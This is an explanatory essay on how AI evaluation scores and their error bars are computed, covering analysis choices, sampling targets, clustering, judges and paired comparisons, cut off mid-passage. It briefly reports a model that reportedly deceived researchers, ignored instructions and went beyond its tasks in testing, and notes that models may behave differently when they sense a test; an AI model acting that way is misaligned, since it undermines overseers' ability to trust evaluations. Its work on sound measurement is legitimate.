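# Reporting analysis choices and uncertainty in AI evaluation results

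## How an evaluation score is made and what its error bar covers

To evaluate a language model, testers give it a set of inputs, grade its responses and combine the grades into a score, such as the share of exam questions it answered correctly or the share of dangerous requests it refused. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and government institutes and outside researchers produce their own. Careful reports include a margin of error with the score. That margin normally accounts for chance in which questions the test contains, and for little else. The testers also made decisions that could reasonably have gone another way, and some of the alternatives would have produced a different score.

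Terms for the parts of a test vary. Here, an *item* is one question or task, and a *trial* is one attempt by a model at one item. Evaluators often run several trials per item because a model's output varies from run to run. The *harness* is the software around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's words), any tools, the loop that lets the model act repeatedly, and the limits on time or length. Testing an "agent" means testing a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Simple code can grade answers when there is an answer key. For free text, evaluators often use a *judge*, a second language model that grades the first one's answers, usually against a written rubric.

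Evaluators then combine the grades into a score, and their choice of method alone can change what the score means. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its trials. Over three trials, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. All three percentages are legitimate scores, and they suit different uses.

The *analysis pipeline* is all the steps from picking items to the published number. An *analysis choice* is a step where a competent evaluator could reasonably have done something else.

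### From raw answers to "82% ± 2"

In an invented safety test, a team wants to know how often a chatbot responds safely to requests for help with fraud. The team writes 420 such requests and sends them to the chatbot.

| Step | What the team did | What another competent team might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Dropped 20 requests that reviewers found ambiguous | Kept all 420 |
| Harness | Ran the model with no system prompt | Used the system prompt of the public product |
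| Decoding settings | Ran one trial per item at the default temperature (how much randomness goes into picking each next word) | Ran five trials, or set the temperature to zero |
| Retries | Resent a request when the reply came back empty | Counted an empty reply as a refusal |
| Judge | Used one judge model and one rubric | Took a majority vote of three judges |
| Parsing | Took the last "safe" or "unsafe" in the judge's output as the verdict | Required a fixed format and sent failures to a person |
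| Borderline answers | Counted 14 refusals that leaked some useful detail as safe | Counted them as unsafe |
| Aggregation | Reported the share of items graded safe | Averaged over types of fraud with equal weight |

The score is 328 safe answers out of 400, or 82%. The team did nothing wrong in reaching it, but grading the 14 leaky refusals as unsafe would have made it 314 out of 400, or 78.5%. If the model answered 9 of the 20 dropped requests safely, and none of those 9 was a leaky refusal, restoring the 20 would give 80.2% under the lenient grading and 76.9% under the stricter grading.

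The "± 2" comes from a short calculation. The *standard error* is the estimated standard deviation of a score over repetitions of the measurement. The usual estimate, which NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes, divides the standard deviation of the item results by the square root of the number of items. (NIST is the US standards agency.) For items that score 0 or 1, with a share p of ones among n items, that is

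SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.82 × 0.18/400) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2 points. A *confidence interval* is a range computed so that it contains the target quantity in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. Here it runs 1.96 standard errors either way, from 78.2% to 85.8%. A reader who takes "82% ± 2" for a 95% interval will therefore picture a range about half as wide as it should be, and the notation alone gives no way to tell.

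*Coverage* is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the target quantity. An interval labeled 95% may have coverage of 95% or 60%, depending on what varies from one repetition to the next. The formula above assumes that a team draws 400 new requests each time and changes nothing else in the table. (If the target is the model's score on these exact 400 requests, rather than on requests like them, the interval is too wide.) So the error bar covers *sampling error*, the uncertainty from having drawn these items and trials rather than others.

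Messing (2026) notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the error bars for several benchmarks cover only the variation between reruns of the same items. OpenAI calculates error bars this way in its system cards, the documents that accompany its models, and warns there that the method "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". SWE-bench, a widely used software engineering benchmark, reports scores without intervals.

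### What more items can and cannot fix

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so four times as many items halve it. Adding items does not reduce the variation from analysis choices. If a lenient judge adds 2 points to the score on 400 items, it will add about 2 points on 10,000.

Suppose the invented team's score would vary with a standard deviation of 2 points across all the defensible judges, prompts and grading rules, and suppose the target is the average over them. The team picks one combination and prints the usual interval. If the errors follow a bell curve, this is what happens as the test grows:

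| Items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.9 | ± 3.8 | 83% |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | ± 1.9 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | ± 0.8 | 29% |

More data lowers the interval's coverage, because the interval narrows around the answer that one pipeline gives. Messing found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote. Three judge models scored 4,676 of these comparisons under five prompt wordings. An ordinary 95% interval from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but only 78% coverage with 2,000. The "true" value was the average over all the judges and prompts. Coverage would not drop for a reader who only wanted to know how one judge would grade under one prompt, but probably few readers want that.

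Averaging over pipelines does not remove bias. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. Bias can enter an evaluation at several points. The judges on a panel may all be too lenient. The items may leave out part of the subject. In Messing's example, a toxicity benchmark with no coded hate speech gives precise but incomplete estimates. The model may behave differently when the input suggests a test, which NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government institutes, lists as a common problem. The grading may also penalize a better answer. Anthropic describes a flight-booking item that its Claude Opus 4.5 model "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the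 customer better.

A standard error, however large, will not reveal any of this. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as human grades on a sample of the same answers, which NAAIMES recommends for any automated judge. Skipping that check is common and harmful. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calls running significance tests on raw judge scores the most dangerous of the statistical mistakes it discusses.

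### Why choosing after seeing the data raises the error rate

So far the team has chosen its grading rule without regard to the result. In practice, people often make such choices after seeing the data, and psychologists showed fifteen years ago that this raises error rates.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used the name *researcher degrees of freedom* for the many decisions a researcher makes along the way: whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which measures to combine. To show how much room these leave, they ran a real experiment in which undergraduates listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to a control song. By their birth dates, the Beatles listeners came out nearly a year and a half younger. The result was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.040. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this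 extreme if there is no real effect, and by convention anything under 0.05 counts as significant.)

They then simulated 15,000 datasets with no effect in them and counted how often an analyst would find one anyway. A single fixed test should give a false positive 5% of the time. The rate rose to 9.5% for an analyst who could test either of two related outcomes or their average, and to 7.7% for one who tested after 20 observations per group and added ten more if the result wasn't significant. With both of those freedoms, plus a choice of control variables and the option to drop a condition, it reached 60.7%. The 60.7% figure assumes small samples and an analyst who uses every available freedom, so it shouldn't be applied directly to AI benchmarks, but flexibility in the analysis raises the chance of a false positive there too.

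Simmons and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity about the right decision and the wish for a result, not to dishonesty. In about 30 articles they reviewed, researchers who discarded slow reaction times had set the cutoff anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Because each cutoff was defensible, a researcher could easily favor one that gave the desired result.

The simulated analyst tries several analyses and reports the one that worked, but many researchers could truthfully say that they ran only one. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that their stated error rate can still be wrong. If y is the data and φ is the full set of analysis choices, a researcher who fixes φ in advance computes the test statistic T(y; φ), and the stated error rate holds. A researcher who looks at the data and then makes sensible choices computes T(y; φ(y)), which is also a single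 test, but different data would have led to a different one. In Gelman and Loken's view, most researchers are in this second position, and they sincerely deny the criticism because they hear it as an accusation of running many tests and picking the best one.

A single test can still mislead if the team chooses its grading rule after reading transcripts. Suppose two models are equally safe, and a team has two defensible rules for comparing them, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The team reads some transcripts, decides which rule makes more sense, and runs one test. If the reading tends to steer the team towards the rule that shows a difference, a false alarm can occur whenever either rule would have produced one. For independent rules, the chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. With ten such rules, it is 40%. Real rules overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but still above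 5%.

The same applies to the 14 leaky refusals. Perhaps the team read those transcripts because 78.5% looked oddly low, then reasonably decided that the leaked details were harmless. If the score had been 84%, the team might never have read them. The standard error is calculated as if the lenient rule would have applied in every repetition, even though it would not have.

Gelman and Loken admit that it is odd to fault people for analyses they never ran, but they argue that anyone who reports a p-value is open to this criticism, because a p-value is by definition a statement about what would have happened with other data. Coverage is the same kind of statement. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, added that disclosing how many analyses a team ran is therefore not enough, since the missing information concerns data the team never saw. Gelman and Loken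 also say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error. A 2-point lead may disappear under a different sensible grading rule, but a jump from 40% to 80% safe will not.

### Which freedoms are new

Nearly all of this applies to AI evaluations too. Evaluators still decide which items to drop, when to stop collecting trials, which metric to emphasize and which statistical model to fit. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists additional choices: prompt wording, model version, decoding settings such as temperature, and rules for retrying failed calls and parsing answers from free text. Many of these have no principled default. Trying another setting takes seconds and costs cents, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit more people, and readers of the published paper cannot detect attempts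 that go unreported.

Parsing can matter more than the other items on that list. Messing measured how much prompt wording affects scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, using five versions of the prompt. One version lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies to it broke off early. After Messing excluded that version, prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Keeping it and grading the broken-off replies as wrong would have raised that share to 70%. The exclusion is easy to defend, and Messing disclosed it. Without that disclosure, readers would have seen only one of the two numbers.

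Vaccaro also ran a demonstration on anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Some of that spread is surely real, because the versions differed in model, questions, prompt and treatment of outliers, and models may well differ in how they anchor. But the demonstration shows how easily someone could select three models that agree and present them as a robustness check. Vaccaro's argument is about behavioral experiments, and he grants that conventional benchmarks leave less room for such choices because they have fixed test sets and standard metrics. A safety test with its own prompts, judge and rubric, like the invented one above, seems closer to a behavioral experiment.

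### What rides on the number

Suppose the invented team works for a developer that releases a model only if at least 80% of its answers are safe. The model scores 82% and is released. If the team had graded the 14 leaky refusals the other way, the model would have scored 78.5% and been held back. The printed "± 2" doesn't show that the release decision depended on a grading rule.

Release decisions depend on test results. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal testing the model had reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Economists also use benchmark scores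 to estimate how much human work AI could replace, Messing notes, so overstated precision carries over into forecasts by people who never saw the test. Benchmarks have also affected the field's funding. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) says that a poor result on a 1987 speech benchmark helped bring on a long slump in AI research and that a 2012 result on the image benchmark ImageNet ended it.

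Regulators have started to ask for more than a score. According to NAAIMES, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Evaluators have few settled conventions for showing these. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST sought comments on draft guidance in early 2026, says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

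## Deciding what the score is meant to estimate

The standard error of 1.9 points in the invented safety test is right for a claim about requests like the 400 that the team sent. For a claim about those exact 400, a smaller standard error would be right. The two claims have different *target quantities*, the target quantity being whatever the score is meant to estimate. (Statisticians call it the estimand.)

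*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. If each model always gives the same answer to the same question, B would win every rerun of this exam by two questions. But if the exam had used a different 100 questions from the same source, A's count would typically have changed by about 5. A two-question lead is therefore weak evidence about which model would do better on a new set of questions from that source.

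### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, NIST named these two targets in its report AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is its expected score on the wider population of similar items. "Expected" means averaged over the randomness in the model's answers.

A small statistical model makes the difference precise. Each item i has a success probability pᵢ, the share of trials the model would get right if it attempted that item forever. Benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢ over the n items in the test. For generalized accuracy, the n items are a sample from a population, and the target is the average of pᵢ over that whole population. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) sets up benchmark scores in this way, with k trials on each item. If the trials are independent, the variance of the score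 is

Var(score) = B/n + W/(nk).

B is the between-item variance, which measures how much pᵢ differs from item to item. W is the within-item variance, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how inconsistent the model is on a single item. Wang calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. Both terms count for generalized accuracy, but B/n drops out for benchmark accuracy because the items are fixed.

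### The two standard errors by hand

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, a judge grades each answer right or wrong, and model A attempts every item 5 times. It gets 70% of the 1,000 trials right. The between-item variance is 0.15 and the within-item variance is 0.06. (They add up to 0.21, or 0.7 × 0.3, as they must for scores of 0 and 1.)

| Target | Variance of the score | Standard error | 95% interval |
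|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.06/1,000 = 0.00006 | 0.8 points | 68.5% to 71.5% |
| Generalized accuracy | 0.15/200 + 0.06/1,000 = 0.00081 | 2.8 points | 64.4% to 75.6% |

The interval for generalized accuracy is almost four times as wide as the one for benchmark accuracy, and more trials would increase that ratio. With 100 trials per item, the standard error for benchmark accuracy would fall to 0.2 points. The standard error for generalized accuracy would fall only to 2.7 points, because nearly all of it comes from the sampling of items.

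An evaluator can calculate the standard error for generalized accuracy without estimating B and W separately. Averaging the 5 trials on each item gives 200 item averages with a variance of 0.15 + 0.06/5 = 0.162, and √(0.162/200) gives the same 2.8 points. The standard error for benchmark accuracy requires a separate estimate of W, which takes at least two trials per item. With only one trial each, the evaluator cannot tell how much of the 0.21 variance comes from inconsistency and how much from difficulty.

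A common shortcut treats the 1,000 trials as 1,000 independent items. It gives √(0.21/1,000), or 1.4 points, which is wrong for both targets: nearly twice too large for benchmark accuracy and half of what generalized accuracy requires. (Clustered standard errors, which treat the trials on one item as a group, avoid the mistake.)

Suppose model B scores 73% on the same test, with the same within-item variance. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error of the 3-point gap is √(0.00006 + 0.00006), or 1.1 points, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.9 to 5.1, so B is better on this benchmark. For generalized accuracy, the standard error also depends on how much the gap between the models varies across items. Say the variance of the gap is 0.06, which is well below what we would expect for two unrelated models, because the same items tend to be hard for different models. The standard error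 is then √(0.06/200 + 0.00012), or 2.0 points, and the interval runs from −1.0 to 7.0, so we can't conclude from these data that B is better on items of this kind. This calculation uses the pairing of items. Without pairing, the interval would be about twice as wide.

### What NIST found with 22 models

NIST compared ways of calculating these intervals using simulated data and the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual exam). Some pairs of models, like A and B above, differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

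NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, compares the usual formula with the alternatives on GPQA-Diamond. The usual formula, which produced the fraud test's error bar, gives an interval that is much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. In the worked example, with one trial per item, it gives √(0.21/200), or 3.2 points. That figure includes the differences in difficulty between items, which are irrelevant if the items will never change, so the correct figure for benchmark accuracy is √(0.06/200), or 1.7 points. For generalized accuracy, 3.2 points is correct, and running 5 trials per item reduces it to 2.8 points.

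So the error bar that most people learn first happens to suit the broader target. It is too wide for a claim about one fixed test, but that is probably less harmful than being too narrow.

NIST also tried a *generalized linear mixed model*, or GLMM, a kind of regression that other fields use widely and AI evaluators rarely do. In a simple version for right-or-wrong answers, the log-odds that model m gets item i right are

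log(pₘᵢ/(1 − pₘᵢ)) = aₘ + bᵢ,

where aₘ is the model's ability and bᵢ is how easy the item is. The regression treats the values of bᵢ as draws from a bell curve. Averaging the predicted pₘᵢ over the whole curve, and not just over the items in the test, gives generalized accuracy. In NIST's comparison the GLMM produced similar scores to the simpler methods with narrower intervals. The gain depends on assumptions, such as the shape of that curve, which the simpler methods do not need. NIST says the intervals are right when the model is well specified and that evaluators can check some of the assumptions.

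The regression also separates between-item from within-item variance, which a plain score doesn't show. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: Penguins in a Table, which asks about small tables of data, and Formal Fallacies, which asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each question more consistently on Penguins than on Formal Fallacies, but their success varied more across the Penguins questions. Rerunning the same Penguins questions would therefore change the score little, while replacing them would change it more. This is why two tasks with the same score and number of items can need quite different intervals.

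A weakness of generalized accuracy is that someone has to decide which questions count as "items like those in the benchmark". In NIST's data, the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, so a population with half as much chemistry would have a different generalized accuracy. Matching new questions to the benchmark by labeled difficulty would not solve this problem, because the question writers' labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

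### Prompts, judges and harnesses

A repeat of the evaluation could change the prompt wording, the judge or the harness as well as the items. The evaluator has to decide whether to treat each of these factors as *fixed* or *sampled*. If a factor is fixed, every repeat uses the same setting, so the standard error excludes the factor's variance and the claim holds only for that setting. If a factor is sampled, the setting used is one of many that could have been used, so the standard error includes the factor's variance and the claim extends to those other settings.

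Suppose that in the example above, rewording the prompt moves model A's score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and changing the judge moves it with a standard deviation of 2. The team used one prompt and one judge. Ignoring interactions between the factors, the same 70% then supports four claims:

| Claim about model A's 70% | Variance (squared points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These 200 items, this prompt, this judge | 0.6 | 0.8 |
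| Items like these, this prompt, this judge | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Items like these, any reasonable wording, this judge | 8.1 + 2.25 = 10.35 | 3.2 |
| Items like these, any reasonable wording, any reasonable judge | 10.35 + 4 = 14.35 | 3.8 |

The 95% interval grows from ± 1.5 to ± 7.4 points. The team can't calculate the last two rows from its own results because it used only one prompt and one judge. It would have to run others to measure the variation.

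Researchers disagree about which factors to treat as sampled and which as fixed. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as sampled but judges and temperature as fixed. He argues that people choose a judge on purpose and seldom want to generalize to a population of judges, and that temperature is more like the dose of a drug. He counts each agent harness as another prompt variant, so harnesses are sampled too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats judges as sampled, which matters a great deal when comparing two systems. A judge's leniency cancels out if it applies equally to both systems, but a judge that happens to favor one of them biases the comparison, and adding items does not reduce that bias.

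The paper's formula for the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect is 1.96 × √(2σ²), where σ² is the error variance of one system's score relative to the others. If the amount by which judges favor particular systems has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the test uses one judge, that difference cannot fall below 4.2 points, even with a million items. Using three judges would lower this minimum to 2.4 points. Treating the judge as fixed removes the minimum, but then the finding is only that B beats A according to this judge.

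A judge is fixed when a benchmark's rules name it and everyone uses it, because it is then part of the test. It is sampled when it stands in for any competent grader, which is probably what most readers assume. Messing's statistical model treats judges as fixed, but his interval includes variance for generalizing to new judges. He notes that this makes the interval too wide for a fixed panel, covering the target 99% to 100% of the time. An interval for the fixed panel would keep the judges and prompts as they are and resample only the items.

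A factor counts as sampled only if the options tested represent the wider set. An evaluator can learn little about judges in general from three judge models made by one company. The options also have to measure the same thing. Messing, for example, requires prompt variants to share the task or rubric, the answer format, the reasoning level and the scoring mode. A fixed factor can be fixed at the wrong setting. The hypothetical safety team ran the chatbot with no system prompt. If its claim is about the public product, the team is right to fix the harness, but it should use the product's harness, and no standard error will account for the difference.

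For some safety claims, an average over prompts is the wrong quantity to estimate, because attackers don't pick prompts at random. For one set of jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model past its refusals), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports a worst-case rate. An attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. This rate is a different quantity from the average refusal rate and can be far lower on the same responses.

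### Intervals that count only reruns

A *rerun-only interval* includes variation between repeated trials but treats the items as fixed. This interval (the first row of the table above) is sound for benchmark accuracy if there are enough trials, but it is too narrow for anything broader.

In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI described using a bootstrap to calculate intervals for its scores. For each problem, OpenAI resamples the model's attempts with replacement and recalculates the score many times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. OpenAI warned that these intervals can be too tight because they leave out variation between problems, especially when pass rates are near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts.

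The warning about extreme pass rates concerns a separate fault, which affects benchmark accuracy too. If a model fails all its attempts at a problem, every resample contains only failures, so the problem adds nothing to the interval, even if the model would succeed one time in ten. With k attempts per item, the method's estimate of the within-item variance is on average (k − 1)/k of the true value. With 5 attempts per item, the 0.8 points in the example would come out as 0.7. With a single attempt, the interval would have zero width.

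The GPT-5 system card describes a simulated network attack in which OpenAI's ChatGPT agent first failed all 16 attempts at one scenario. In a later round, it succeeded once in 30 attempts. If its true success rate is 1 in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing all 16 of the first attempts, but resampling those failures would always give an estimate of 0%.

Other evaluators also hold the items fixed. According to Messing, MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), PaperBench (replicating AI research papers), and the evaluation company Vals.ai all report the standard error across repeated runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, uses the spread of trials within each task. Messing reanalyzed its results and found that some gaps between neighboring models are too small to tell the models apart when the intervals are widened. He advises reading all such intervals as lower bounds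 on the uncertainty.

The number after "±" can also describe how much single runs vary. In the same GPT-5 card, the biosecurity group SecureBio reported 41.4 ± 1.7% for one model on a virology test. The 1.7 is the standard deviation across 10 runs. The standard error of the 10-run average would be 1.7/√10, or about 0.5 points. Neither figure includes uncertainty about the choice of questions.

Newer cards still have this problem. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported refusal rates with 95% intervals on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts it had assembled. In describing the test, OpenAI does not state whether the intervals account for variation across new prompts, new attempts, or both.

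### The case for a fixed exam

Some evaluators would see nothing wrong with holding the items fixed, because a benchmark is like an exam in which everyone answers the same questions. On this view, nobody drew the items at random. The benchmark's creators wrote them or collected the ones they could find, and often kept those that earlier models failed. There is no list of all possible items from which these 200 were drawn. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its formulas on questions drawn from "an unseen super-population", and a skeptic can fairly object that no such population exists. An interval for generalized accuracy then describes variation from a random draw that never took place. But the statement "B scored higher than A on this benchmark" is clear, checkable and useful, and its only uncertainty comes from the models' own randomness.

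Some tests are meant to measure performance on their exact questions. Wang gives the examples of a driving theory test with published questions, where the point is to learn those questions, and a set of important open problems, where the point is to solve them. In safety testing, OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure that Astra resists them. The score is meant to measure resistance to those particular jailbreaks, so an interval that reflects only variation between reruns is appropriate.

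But most published claims are about more than the exam. Wang writes that for most evaluations people care about the underlying ability and not the specific questions. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) describes the objective of a benchmark of 494 formatting instructions as finding out how well a model should do on similar tasks. OpenAI's summary of the Astra card calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, which is a claim about jailbreaks in general. OpenAI has that broader target in mind, since it took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker model that wasn't used to generate the training data.

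Benchmark items are rarely a random sample, as the skeptic says, and that is a reason for more doubt about a general claim. If the items came from a convenient or lopsided source, the interval for generalized accuracy is too narrow, because it leaves out the error from the way people picked them. OpenAI acknowledges one such problem in its jailbreak set. Attacker models designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models' low refusal rates are expected and don't represent real traffic. Someone who rejects the imaginary population can consistently publish the narrow interval only if the claim is limited to those exact items.

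The hypothetical safety team faces the same choice. If the developer's rule is that a model must answer at least 80% of these 400 requests safely, the team needs benchmark accuracy. Because it ran only one trial per request, it should run more before reporting an interval. If the rule is about requests for help with fraud in general, the 95% interval is 78.2% to 85.8%, which extends below 80%, so the model has not clearly passed.

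## Computing the sampling error

Once the evaluator has chosen a target quantity, they can compute the sampling error with a few formulas. Statisticians have used these formulas for decades, and Miller is the usual reference for them in AI evaluation. They suit claims about generalized accuracy.

### The standard error of one score

Give item i a score sᵢ, which may be 0 or 1 or a fraction for partial credit. If s̄ is the average over n items, then

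SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

For scores of 0 and 1, this is nearly the same as the shortcut √(p(1 − p)/n) used for the fraud test. For fractional scores, the two can differ a lot. If a model earned half credit on each of 100 items, its scores would not vary and the standard error would be 0, but the shortcut would give 5 points. Using the shortcut for fractional scores is a conservative mistake, since it makes intervals too wide. Miller found this mistake in the report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which used the shortcut even for metrics with partial credit.

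### Items that come in groups

The formula above assumes that items are drawn independently, but reading tests usually ask several questions about one passage, and MGSM, a benchmark of grade-school math, has each problem in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will tend to get several questions about it wrong, so another question about the same passage adds less information than a question about a new passage.

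The clustered standard error corrects for this. It adds a term for every pair of different items i and j in the same cluster c:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_{i≠j} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) ).

When items in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are positive and the standard error grows. If all the scores within a cluster were identical, each cluster would count as a single item. Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models:

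| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM (math in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

The last column is the number of items divided by the square of the ratio. DROP has almost three times as many items as RACE-H, but its score is much less precise.

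Survey statisticians estimate that clustering multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of items in each cluster and ρ measures how alike the scores within a cluster are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical). The MGSM ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested such predictions on real results, including some from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many versions of a math problem from one template. Qiu kept the test at 100 problems and drew them from fewer and fewer templates. The standard deviation of a small math model's score over repeated draws was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10. The ordinary interval stayed about the same width, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Here ρ was about 0.74, and doubling the test from 5 to 10 problems per template would have reduced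 the standard deviation by only 2%.

Clustering the standard error only partly corrects it when there are few clusters, because the test then contains little information about how much clusters differ. Qiu tried resampling whole templates, the bootstrap version of clustering, and got 97% coverage with 50 templates but 85% with 10. A similar method did worse on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 code repositories. For a test of 40 tasks, coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one.

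The remedy is to estimate ρ from other data, such as a pilot or the public results of earlier systems, and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ). This restored coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated tests. It did not work for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was as low as 76%. The correction also depends on ρ being similar in the pilot and the new evaluation, and Qiu did not show that a ρ measured on one model applies to other models. On SWE-bench, the prediction held for a typical system, but ρ varied between systems.

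Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a cluster. It should be the unit that would be new if someone built the test again, such as the passage, the template or the repository. When Qiu grouped the problems in the benchmark MATH-500 by subject and difficulty, the formula fitted well. But the extra variance came from changes in the mix of subjects and difficulty levels between draws, and it disappeared when the mix was held fixed, so the good fit was not evidence that problems in a group share a source.

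### More trials, not a lower temperature

Running more trials per item reduces only the within-item part of the variance. In Miller's example, the model's success probability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, so the between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. Two trials per item cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six cut it by five ninths. No number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds. Extra trials are worth running until the within-item variance divided by the number of trials is small compared with the between-item variance.

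If the model answers a multiple-choice item in its first token, the evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the correct token as the score instead of sampling an answer. This removes the within-item variance. This method does not help when the model reasons at length before answering.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model give (nearly) the same answer every time, but it does not always reduce the total variance as repeated trials would. In Miller's example, if the items are true-or-false, every item with a success probability above one half becomes a certain success and every other item a certain failure. The within-item variance drops from 1/6 to 0, while the between-item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is 1/4 at both temperatures, so a single run is no more precise than before. The evaluator can also no longer reduce the variance by running more trials,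 which at the original temperature could have brought it down to 1/12.

Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score is 67% at the original temperature and 75% at zero. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, unless the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature.

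Real data look much like the first example. Wang measured the noise on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. Most of the noise came from differences between items at 0.2 and from randomness in the answers at 0.8, but the total was about the same.

### Comparing two models

If two models took different tests, or if only their scores and standard errors are public, the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). When both took the same test, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and apply the one-score formula to the differences. This *paired* standard error also equals

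√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B ),

where r is the correlation between the two models' item scores. Models tend to find the same items hard, so r is usually positive and pairing gives a narrower interval at no cost. For clustered items, the clustered formula applied to the differences does both jobs. Miller recommends publishing the gap, its paired standard error and the correlation whenever a report compares models, because readers can't work out the correlation from the two scores.

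In an October 2026 version of the paper, Wang measured how much pairing and averaging help in practice. Wang calculated the paired standard error for every pair of models on a benchmark, rather than an error bar for each model, and did this for more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks. The *total noise* combines within-item variation, which Wang calls prediction noise, and between-item variation, which Wang calls data noise.

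The total noise is predictable. With one trial per item, the paired standard error of the gap is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error of a single score. On a benchmark of 500 items where two models score about 50%, that is 2.2 points, so a gap needs to be about 4.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. A reader can check this using only the published scores. Wang attributes the pattern to most items being either easy or hard for a given model. If two models share the same success probability on each item, and those probabilities follow a U-shaped curve called the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, the variance of the gap on one item is exactly p(1 − p).

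The rule doesn't hold on multiple-choice tests where models score close to random guessing, because the noise there is closer to that of two unrelated models. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so the rule may not hold for refusal rates. Wang also left out clustering, so the rule would probably underestimate the noise on a benchmark like DROP.

In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. That may seem odd, because items differ a great deal in difficulty, but pairing cancels the difficulty that the models share and leaves the randomness in their answers. So averaging over trials helps a comparison more than it helps a single score. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 items, for models that score around 50%:

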